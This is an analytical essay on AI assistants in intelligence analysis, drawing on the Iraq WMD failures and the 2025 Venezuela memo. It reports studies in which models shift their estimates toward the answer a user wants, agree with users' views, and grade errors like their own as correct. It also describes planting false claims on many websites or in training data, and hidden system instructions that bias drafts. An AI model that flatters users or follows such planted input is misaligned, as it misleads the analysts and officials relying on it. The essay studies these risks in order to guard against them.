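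A model's average calibration error can hide much larger errors at particular levels of confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found expected calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. At its highest reported level of confidence, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one percentage point, while Gemini 3.1 was off by 12. At the levels where each was worst calibrated, GPT-5.2 was off by 50 points and Gemini 3.1 by 75. Because the results vary this much, an agency would need to test its own assistant on the kinds of questions it asks.

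Training on human ratings is probably one cause of overconfidence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam closely before this kind of training and less closely afterwards. GPT-4 is obsolete, but raters presumably still like answers that sound sure. Some of the lost information may still be inside the model. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that the probabilities a model computes as it chooses each word are a more reliable guide to its accuracy than the confidence it expresses in words.

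### What a model means by "likely"

Most assessments express likelihood in words rather than percentages, so it also matters whether models and people attach the same odds to those words. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5 and several small open models, to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

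The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and mostly gave similar numbers, though usually somewhat higher ones. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Models also treated opposites more symmetrically. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people.

In a second test, each model converted a numerical probability into a word and later converted the word back into a number. For most models the second number was fairly close to the first, but a few did no better than chance. A drafting assistant that fails this test is no use for putting probabilities into words, even if it interprets such words well.

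The difference over "possible" could distort an assessment. An informant says it is possible that a factory makes nerve agent, meaning roughly one chance in three. An assistant that takes the word to mean about one chance in two may write "roughly even chance" in a draft. Because that phrase comes from the official scale, it carries an authority that the informant never intended. Analysts can reduce this risk by giving the assistant the scale and asking for a percentage beside every probability word. Petridis and colleagues tested the words without any such scale, so their results don't show how well models would keep to one.

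They also describe a study by Belem and colleagues that is more worrying for intelligence work. Models assigned a higher probability to the same expression of uncertainty when it was attached to a statement they believed, and this effect was much larger than in people. An assistant that already believed Iraq had chemical weapons might therefore read "possible" as stronger in a report that supported that belief than in one that didn't. The word would still be in the text, unlike the qualifiers that summaries drop, so a reviewer comparing the draft with the report might notice nothing wrong.

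### Length as a substitute for evidence

Readers also judge certainty from the prose around the probability words. Petridis and colleagues summarise research by Steyvers and colleagues, which found that people overestimate how accurate models' answers are, and that longer explanations make them more confident even when the answers are no more accurate. The Commission had made the same complaint about the 90-page estimate.

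These people were not intelligence analysts, who may be harder to impress. But length used to be at least weak evidence of effort, because somebody had to write the 90 pages. An assistant can produce that many from a single report in minutes. A policymaker would learn more from a line above each key judgment giving the number of independent sources behind it than from the document's length.

### Good forecasts from the same kind of model

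Automated systems built on language models, or bots, have become very good at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. On its scale, zero means that the teams did equally well and a negative score means that the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

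In the spring results, Metaculus found that the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

A separate benchmark gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that AI had probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that systems like these rely on prediction markets. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making this objection, but *The copier line* gives it some support. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for some questions, and of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. An entrant could therefore do well by copying the price. Metaculus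 hid the professionals' forecasts from its bots to prevent such copying.

The best forecasting systems work very differently from an assistant in a chat window. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several searches in parallel before it forecasts and then combines the results of several runs, according to its maker. The best-placed open-source bot collects forecasts from several models and by default uses the median. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also lists standard methods that developers can use to correct a model's probabilities afterwards. Metaculus entered 65 bots that used various models with one fixed prompt, and none finished in the spring's top ten. Even that prompt made the model describe how each outcome might come about, give extra weight to the status quo and finish with a number.

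Suppose a model is asked five times whether a government will fall by June, and it answers 60%, 70%, 75%, 90% and 97%. A forecasting system takes the middle answer, 75%. If past events it rated at 75% happened only two times in three, it lowers the figure to 67%. An analyst who asks the same model once might get the 97% answer, with a persuasive one-page draft explaining why the government is finished. That draft would be badly overconfident even though the model's forecasting record was excellent.

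Agencies can easily copy part of this by asking for a number on an important question several times and taking the median. Correcting the numbers against past results is much harder, because an agency needs to know how its past judgments turned out.

### Questions that rarely get an answer

A typical Metaculus question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Tesla publishes the exact number within weeks. Whether Iraq had chemical weapons in October 2002 was a question about a hidden fact, and the agencies got a firm answer only because the United States invaded.

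Even an honest attempt at scoring proves little without many answers. If an office makes 20 judgments at 90% confidence and 18 turn out to be right, it looks perfectly calibrated. But an office that is right only 80% of the time would get 18 or more right about one time in five. A bot maker can collect hundreds of answers in a year, while an office working on one country's weapons programme might wait decades for 20.

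Secret questions also lack some of the help that tournament forecasters get. There is no market price for the location of a hidden laboratory, and a foreign government may be planting false evidence about it. In *The Incalculable Element*, Brown (2024), a self-described sceptic writing in the CIA's journal, objects more broadly that the important questions concern will and intent, which no amount of data will make predictable. The tournament results have weakened this argument, because geopolitics and elections are among the subjects on which the bots now keep up with professionals. His point about deception is stronger, because news stories can be wrong but are seldom the work of a hostile intelligence service trying to fool one particular reader.

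An agency could get more answers by breaking a large question into smaller ones with dates. Directive 203 already asks analysts to name developments that would change their judgments, and many of these would make good forecasting questions. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, four months before the war. For each suspect site, analysts could have written down the probability that inspectors would find chemical munitions. They might have explained every empty site as proof of Iraqi concealment, but a forecast of 80% would still have been recorded as a miss.

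## Agreement among sources and agencies that are not independent

Analysts who doubt a report look for a second source, and an agency that doubts its own judgment asks whether other agencies agree. Both checks work only if the second source or agency could have given a different answer. Before the Iraq war, officials mistook one informant's stories for evidence from several people. They also mistook a belief that several agencies shared for separate findings. Assistants could add to both errors, because a search can return the same claim many times and because models from different makers tend to make the same mistakes.

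### Curveball's hundred reports

The October 2002 estimate said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because of reports that it made them in mobile plants. According to the WMD Commission, virtually all of this information came from Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer. He talked to a foreign intelligence service, which passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but refused to let Americans question him. The agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Its human intelligence service did not try to check his credibility, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should do that.

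Three other people had each given one report about mobile plants. One was the Iraqi National Congress defector whom the agency had already labelled a fabricator, and another took back his story after the war. The estimate still cited "multiple sensitive sources".

In a hypothetical example, an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that the plants exist, and a report of them is three times as likely if they exist as if they don't. Three independent reports would raise the probability to 90%, but three reports from one man repeating himself should raise it only to 50%.

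The biological weapons analysts knew how much they relied on Curveball, but many other officials did not. In autumn 2002 a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. Analysts on other subjects often had no way to check such an assumption, because CIA reports described their sources poorly. The agency began to improve the descriptions only in September 2004.

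Some of the apparent corroboration for Curveball's claims came from Curveball himself. After the invasion, American and allied forces found two trailers that the CIA called probable mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified components like those he had described. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

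### Allied services and the forged uranium papers

At a CIA meeting in December 2002, an operations officer argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst in a written summary and mentioned that several allied services also found Curveball credible.

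The intelligence services' agreement about Curveball was very weak evidence because they were all judging the same man's story. In April 2002 one service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, yet it continued to support his reporting officially. In January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned that no service had been able to verify his story.

Circular reporting is harder to detect when services exchange reports without identifying the source. The WMD Commission thought that such exchanges, of analysis as well as reports, helped explain why Western services seemed so unanimous about Iraq.

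The story that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger had the same weakness. One foreign service gave the CIA three reports on it, and the CIA eventually concluded that they were based on forged documents. The service had claimed to have corroboration but wouldn't identify the source. One of the forgeries referred to a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, which was a Friday, and the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as fakes as soon as it reviewed them. An assistant given the documents could have caught the wrong weekday in seconds, but the CIA's analysts didn't request copies until months after the US embassy in Rome received them.

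### "Most agencies believe"

The estimate said that most agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency based this conclusion on the aluminum tubes and would not have reached it without them. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets, but it reached the same conclusion from other evidence, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together, and the Niger reports.

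So the department rejected the CIA's main reason, and the CIA thought the department's reasons insufficient on their own. A reader who accepted the department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of everything else would have concluded that the case was unproven. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency to dissent on the overall judgment, took roughly that position. The phrase "most agencies believe" gave only the majority's shared conclusion, which hid the conflict between their reasons.

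It also gave every agency equal weight. A senior intelligence official complained to the WMD Commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Department of Energy, even on a subject that one of them knew far better.

Pressure to agree may have influenced the department's vote. Its analyst at the drafting meetings denied any political pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding. Inside the CIA, the analysts who already believed Curveball also had the final say on whether he was reliable. The operations officer who doubted him recalled that the head of operations told her she wasn't qualified to judge him and should leave it to the analysts. The head of operations didn't remember the conversation but agreed that it was the analysts' decision.

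After the September 2001 attacks, reformers wanted the agencies to share more, because each had held information that the others lacked. The Commission found that most analysts already thought the same thing about Iraq. Sharing information gives each analyst more evidence, but it also makes analysts' errors more alike.

### The effective number of judgments

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters. If n judgments are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, together they are worth

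n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judgments. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The formula comes from averaging. The average of n independent judgments has an error variance (the usual measure of how widely errors scatter) n times smaller than that of a single judgment. If the errors are correlated, some of them no longer cancel out, and the variance shrinks only by the factor that the formula gives.

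| Correlation between errors | 2 judgments | 4 judgments | 16 judgments | 100 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Sixteen judgments correlated at 0.5 are worth about two independent ones, and adding more can never raise the total above two, because the limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation. Four judgments correlated at 0.2 are worth more than a hundred correlated at 0.5. An agency that wants a better answer should therefore look for someone with different evidence or a different method before asking another office that reads the same files.

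Nobody measured the correlation between the agencies' errors in 2002, and it was certainly not the same for every pair of agencies. Researchers can measure this correlation for language models by asking them all thousands of questions with known answers.

### How alike models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same prompt had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, where most pairs came from different prompts.

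That comparison exaggerates the effect, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Two answers to one question share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if they disagree. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was still about 0.7. But some of the effect remained, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs did.

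Neither study collected answers from people, so neither shows whether models are more alike than people are. Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Shared errors matter more to an analyst than shared correct answers, which do no harm. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they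 came from different companies.

Agreement on wrong answers easily exceeds the baseline of random guessing, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. But analysts should worry about these shared temptations, such as the mistaken belief in 2002 that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for centrifuges.

More recent results are no better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded correct minority answers, much as the estimate's count of agencies gave too little weight to the Department of Energy's expertise on the tubes.

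In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

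Kohli estimates that panels of people on the same task were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This range is probably too high for intelligence agencies, because the estimate assumes that people are strangers who label sentences separately, while analysts read one another's drafts, attend the same meetings and often learned the job from the same colleagues.

Even the formula can underestimate how often everyone is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times as often as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. That is only 17 problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would have produced the same pattern, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But there is a sound reason to expect a gap like this. Correlations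 between pairs can't reveal a single cause, such as a false belief common in the training text, that misleads every model at the same time.

### What a second model adds

Buying assistants from different companies protects an agency from shared errors less than one would expect. In Kohli's test, the correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the seven were worth 1.9 independent judges, less than the original nine were worth. Chen found similarly small differences, with correlations of 0.53 within companies and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

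Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and some build on the same underlying models or train on another model's output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews the use of AI to write and test software, therefore calls different company labels weak evidence that models are independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found little usable diversity among them.

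Combining models still helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, by Nogueira and colleagues, combining models also made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models had been independent. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality, though combining models rarely beat using the best single one.

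At a correlation of 0.39, a second model raises the effective number of judges from 1 to about 1.4. That is worth a few seconds and a few cents, as long as nobody describes the result as two independent assessments.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. The nine models Kohli tested were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed and 63.1% of the time when they didn't, so a split vote was a good reason to look more closely. An agency could run several models on the same question, send the disagreements to a specialist, and treat unanimity as only weak evidence that the answer is right. The specialist should see each model's reasons as well as its answer. Otherwise the agency will repeat the mistake of reporting what "most agencies believe" without the reasons behind each view.

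A model checking another model's draft can also miss errors it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders marked such errors as correct, so they overrated models that were less accurate than themselves. The overrating was often worse for models from the grader's own company.

### Discussion, and many users of one assistant

Some systems have several AI agents discuss a question before they answer. Discussion can bring out facts that one agent missed, but it also lets the agents copy one another. Models readily defer to claims attributed to experts, so one agent that sounds authoritative might well persuade the rest. If the discussion ends with the agents choosing one of their original answers, Chen's result applies, and the discussion can't help with questions that all of them got wrong.

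People also often fail to give independent judgments. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) cites the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, when President Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves to protect their standing. A model has no career to protect, but its training also inclines it to agree. Collecting each answer and its reasons before any person or model sees the others guards against both problems.

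That precaution fails if analysts in different agencies have already consulted the same assistant. Analysts who never meet may each sincerely report an independent view, even though their drafts began with the same summary. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several studies arguing that widespread use of models could make people's creative work more alike. Those studies concern creative work, but analysts also rely on models to suggest ideas.

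An experiment on hiring shows how this could affect which evidence gets read. Kim and colleagues had models rank job applicants for simulated employers, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak enough that good human recruiters would have rejected them too. But if 20 offices let assistants choose which reports analysts read, the same reports could go unread in all of them.

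### Repeated claims and planted ones

If an analyst in 2002 had searched the files for mobile weapons plants, Curveball's reports would have matched very well, because they dealt with little else. There were roughly 103 reports on the subject from all four sources. Even if the search had picked ten of them at random, all ten would have been Curveball's about three times in four. An assistant could then have written, with ten correct citations, that numerous reports described mobile plants. The finished papers that repeated his claims would have made the evidence look even broader.

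The remedy is to group reports by origin before the assistant counts them. Each report could carry a permanent source number that reveals nothing about the person's identity. The assistant could then write "one source, in ten reports" and search again for evidence from other sources.

Shared sources are harder to detect when reports come through allied services, because two services that both receive Curveball's reports might give him different source numbers. An assistant could still look for unusual details that the reports have in common. Curveball, for example, claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed several co-workers. If two supposedly separate sources described the same accident in the same way, an analyst would have good reason to ask whether they were the same man. Software can compare thousands of reports this way, which no human reader has time to do.

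Deliberate deception is a harder problem. The WMD Commission reported that by the early 1990s US agencies had found that Iraq was trying to flood their collection with false information. To do this, Iraq needed people who could get a story to American intelligence officers. A government today can publish a false claim on hundreds of websites, using a language model to reword it for each one, and somebody's assistant may find it. Tools that summarise public material, such as the CIA's OSIRIS, are an obvious target. The method should work best on obscure subjects, where an assistant will find few genuine pages alongside the planted ones.

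Grouping by origin helps less here, because the deceiver has worked to make the pages look unrelated. Asking a second model may not help either. If both assistants search the same web, they will find the same pages. If developers have trained several models on those pages, all the models may repeat the claim without searching. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* raises the same concern about software, where corrupted training data can affect every model in a group. Analysts would do better to compare the claim with evidence that the deceiver can't easily alter, such as their own satellite images.

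### Explanations that nobody considers

Agreement also limits which explanations analysts consider. Over 12 years, the US agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region told the WMD Commission that such a paper would have been very hard to publish, even as an exercise in contrary thinking. The Commission accepted that analysts would probably still have reached the wrong conclusion, but thought that a serious discussion would have warned policymakers that the weapons might be gone.

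Srivatsan (2026), in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*, argues that AI makes this kind of neglect worse. Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval officer, writes that military systems generate unlikely scenarios but give them low confidence scores and put them in annexes that commanders don't read. The article's main example is the 2026 conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, in which Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. According to the article, planning systems had rated such escalation improbable because Iran had avoided it before.

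The article gives no measurements of how the systems ranked anything, so this is only a plausible hypothesis. A low score for an event that later happened doesn't prove that the score was wrong. The stronger point is that a system that sorts scenarios by probability alone will show them to the commander in the wrong order. A 5% chance that a fifth of the world's oil stops moving deserves more attention than a 60% chance of a minor skirmish.

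Better evidence supports the first half of the claim, that models can produce unusual ideas but seldom offer them. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models asked for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The answers also contained 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Answers with only one metaphor nearly always used the river. The researchers also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

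The practical lesson probably carries over from metaphors to weapons programmes, though the subjects are very different. An analyst who asks a model for a single explanation of Iraq's behaviour is likely to get the conventional one, and four more models may only repeat it. Asking one model for ten explanations, including some that most experts would reject, is more likely to produce something new. Somebody would still have to take the unusual ones seriously. The agencies failed to do so before the war, when a human source told them that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons of mass destruction because that would be suicide in the Middle East.

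## Political pressure on assessments

An analyst with an unpopular explanation has to persuade colleagues, and may have to contradict an official who has already publicly said the opposite. Politicization is hard to prove, because analysts who give way often believe the evidence persuaded them. Assistants could make politicization worse in three ways. An analyst's request can reveal which answer somebody wants, officials can ask a chatbot instead of an analyst, and whoever controls a model's training or instructions can influence all its answers.

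### Orders, hints and selective quotation

In 1967 General William Westmoreland reduced the estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam to show progress, over the objections of CIA analyst Samuel Adams. The Tet Offensive exposed the undercount a few months later. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, calls this the classic case of direct manipulation, which may be the rarest form of political pressure because it leaves evidence. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who also worked in the White House, recounts that in Baghdad in March 2005, before a call with the president, a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and changed "minimal progress" to "progress", and she printed the edited version.

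Political pressure is usually indirect. Officials keep asking the same question, or stop meeting with analysts who give unwelcome answers, and other analysts infer which answers are wanted. The CIA's definition of politicization covers this too, because it includes any "unprofessional manipulation of information and judgments" to please policymakers, even if unintentional. Tight deadlines count only if they skew a judgment.

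Officials can also leave an assessment unchanged but quote only the parts that help them. Warner (2019) points out in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* that their opponents do the same. In 1969 Senator J. William Fulbright complained in a hearing that what the CIA's director had told him in secret about Soviet missiles "sure didn't sound like" the defence secretary's public claims. The secretary couldn't refute this without revealing secrets.

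Analysts sometimes slant assessments to suit their own politics. In the late 1960s CIA economists insisted that Cambodia's ruler would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. They dropped this view only in mid-1970, when Cambodian officers supplied proof that he had. President Nixon suspected deliberate slanting. He disliked the CIA and had his own reasons for making the charge, but he was partly right. According to Warner, a CIA historian later interviewed the people involved and found that some had been determined not to give the military an excuse to expand the war into Cambodia.

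### Whether pressure distorted the Iraq assessments

The WMD Commission questioned the analysts who had worked on Iraq's weapons, and all of them denied changing a judgment under political pressure. The CIA's ombudsman had earlier concluded that they had not, although he thought they had worked under more pressure than any other analysts in the agency's history. The officers responsible for the October 2002 estimate said policymakers had pressed them only to meet the three-week deadline. The commission also defended officials who question analysts hard because they dislike a conclusion. That seems right, since such questions can expose weak evidence as easily as they can intimidate analysts.

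Yet the commissioners also described a climate that discouraged doubt. Some analysts sensed that it would be unwelcome to challenge the accepted view, or even to fail to confirm it. The senior intelligence officer for the Middle East spoke of a "zeitgeist" that came partly from a growing belief that war was inevitable. But he didn't see how the available intelligence could have led analysts to a different conclusion.

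The climate did not improve much after the invasion. In late 2003 an analyst argued that Curveball, the main source on mobile biological weapons plants, had made up his story. The office director accused the analyst of "making waves", and the analyst later had to leave the CIA's weapons center. The analyst said managers were slow to retract Curveball's claims because they worried how a retraction would look to the agency's leaders and to policymakers. The CIA's inspector general gave other reasons, including a wish to let the Iraq Survey Group finish its work. The Commission treated the episode as reluctance to admit error, but if the analyst was right about the managers' motives, the episode comes very close to meeting the CIA's definition of politicization.

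The finding also has a large gap, because the executive order that created the Commission did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Commission therefore did not rule on whether they quoted it selectively.

Two prominent critics think pressure mattered more than the Commission allowed. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, argues that policymakers' preferences can influence analysts indirectly. Joshua Rovner, in a book that Curlee summarises, argues that politicization usually begins when a leader oversells a policy, stakes his credibility on a threat and then needs the analysis to match. Rovner's account fits well with the Commission's report that the White House asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, months before anyone requested the classified estimate that would normally come first. When officials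 later tried to make the two documents consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's key judgments.

The critics and the Commission disagree less than they seem to. The Commission asked whether anyone had changed a judgment, while the critics ask whether analysts would have checked their judgments more carefully if nobody had been planning a war. Analysts can't reliably answer that about themselves. Pressure may well have discouraged people from re-examining the belief in Iraq's weapons, but it probably didn't create that belief, which other countries' intelligence services shared.

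### The Venezuela memo of 2025

In January 2025 the White House adviser Stephen Miller asked for an assessment of whether Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, in the United States. The answer had legal consequences because President Trump wanted to remove people accused of belonging to the gang under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which applies to citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. In February the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government did not control the gang. On 15 March Trump invoked the act anyway and declared that the gang was acting at the Venezuelan government's direction.

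The *New York Times* then revealed the memo. Joe Kent, chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council to "rethink" it and produce a version that reflected "basic common sense". On 3 April he wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. Kent wanted the memo to emphasise that the gang's leaders had sanctuary in Venezuela, and to say more about President Biden's border policy. Savage, Barnes and Haberman, who reported the emails, say the council's acting head, Michael Collins, accepted some of Kent's edits.

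The final version, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), still contradicted the president, judging that the Venezuelan government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang. Kent was reportedly happy with the assessment and ordered its declassification. About a week after its release in May, Gabbard fired Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office told AP that the two opposed Trump, but gave no examples.

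There is an innocent explanation for Kent's first request. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request* notes that more than a month had passed since the first memo, that the US government had new interviews with detained migrants, and that officials normally ask for a fresh look. The FBI also believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. In a January 2025 memo, described in the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S*, the FBI went further and accused the Venezuelan government of using the gang to destabilise the United States. Most other agencies discounted the migrants' statements because the migrants had reasons to incriminate the Venezuelan government and there was no sign of the messages or payments that such a scheme would produce.

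So the question was open enough to revisit. Kent also denied that his edits were political. But the email of 3 April is hard to read as innocent, because the reason it gave for the rewriting was to protect Gabbard and the president.

The council's main conclusion survived, and the pressure mostly affected the material around it. The firings probably matter more for later assessments. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the firings, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. Gabbard's office said it was ending politicization. Richard Betts, the political scientist who argued in 1978 that leaders cause most major failures, thinks the administration's abuses far outweigh any lapses by intelligence officers. But in *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization*, he also warns that trading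 accusations will leave whichever party is out of power unwilling to trust the agencies.

### Requests that reveal the wanted answer

An analyst ordered to revise the Venezuela memo might well paste Kent's emails into an assistant and ask for a new draft. The prompt would then indicate which conclusion a senior official wanted. Allen and Peterson's experiment, in which 14 models analysed invented hospital prices, is a fairly close test of how the assistant might respond.

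The researchers invented the data, so they knew the right answer. Mergers gradually raised prices by about 7% to 10% in three hospital departments and had no effect in three others, so the average increase across all six was 4.17% by the end of the period. Each model analysed the data 30 times for each of the three wordings (15 times for Google's models, which cost more to run). The researchers then relabelled the hospitals as shops and repeated the analyses, for a total of 2,160. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, extracted the results with the model and wording hidden, and a research assistant who checked 46 of the analyses nearly always agreed with its extractions. The results were similar for hospitals and shops, and the more accurate models generally shifted further toward the answer the user wanted.

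The wording also changed the models' methods. They were generally most likely to account for lasting differences between hospitals, as a good analysis should, when the request was neutral. But few models accounted for the effect's gradual build-up, and those that did were mostly the newest ones, when asked to show that prices had risen. In those cases the loaded request seems to have improved the method, because the better method also showed a larger increase. A reviewer who checks only whether the methods are respectable would therefore miss the influence of the wording.

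The researchers had thought that more capable models might resist pressure better, because they might recognise that the user's hopes are irrelevant or hold more firmly to a conclusion they understand well. Another reason to expect this was that developers train models to resist manipulation. The results went against this expectation for models available in late 2025. This could change. Developers could train models to give the same estimate whatever the user hopes for, and Allen and Peterson suggest that they should.

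This experiment had no human participants, so it can't show that models yield to pressure more readily than analysts do. The paper cites a study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their results ranged from a slight negative effect to nearly a threefold increase in the odds, and neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the differences. People evidently disagree widely even when nobody is pressing them. An agency can notice when its analysts disagree, but an assistant that favours the director's view would do so for every analyst who mentioned that view.

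Allen and Peterson cite a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings agreed with users' political views more often than accuracy would justify. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in models from several developers the same year. Those models are long obsolete. Agreeing with someone's opinions is also less harmful than changing an estimate, because a reader can recognise an opinion and discount it.

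Kent's edits suggest a problem that none of these tests measured, which is that an assistant could change an assessment's emphasis without altering any estimate. Kent wanted certain facts to come first and others to get more space. A user who asked an assistant for such changes would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

### Officials who ask a chatbot instead

Officials can also consult a chatbot instead of an analyst. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal portal that already offered Gemini. Officials can therefore easily ask a chatbot about a foreign government, though this isn't evidence that they do so in place of a briefing.

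Kent spent two weeks exchanging emails with people who could refuse him, and he still didn't get the conclusion he needed. An official could ask a chatbot why Venezuela's government is behind the gang, dislike the answer, rephrase the question and have a persuasive page within minutes. The page might not mention that most agencies disagreed. In the study of personal quarrels, a single conversation with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right, and officials may react similarly.

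Assistants could also make it easier to build a case from raw intelligence. Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans sent raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels, according to Curlee. This took a whole office of staff, whereas an assistant with access to the same files could spend an afternoon finding every report that supports a theory for a single official.

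In July 2026 the White House declassified raw reporting to support Trump's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The intelligence agencies had concluded that Beijing "did not intend to try to affect the election". Curlee objects that raw reports need their warnings about source reliability, and that nobody has yet weighed them against everything else the agencies know. An assistant could supply that context, but an official looking for support has little reason to ask for it.

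### Control over the model

A politician who wants to influence a thousand analysts has to frighten or replace many of them. Someone who controls the model they all use could get a similar effect by changing its training or adding a sentence to the instructions it receives before each conversation. Users often can't see these instructions. For example, an instruction to treat a gang's safe haven in Venezuela as a sign of government support would bias every draft about the gang's ties to that government.

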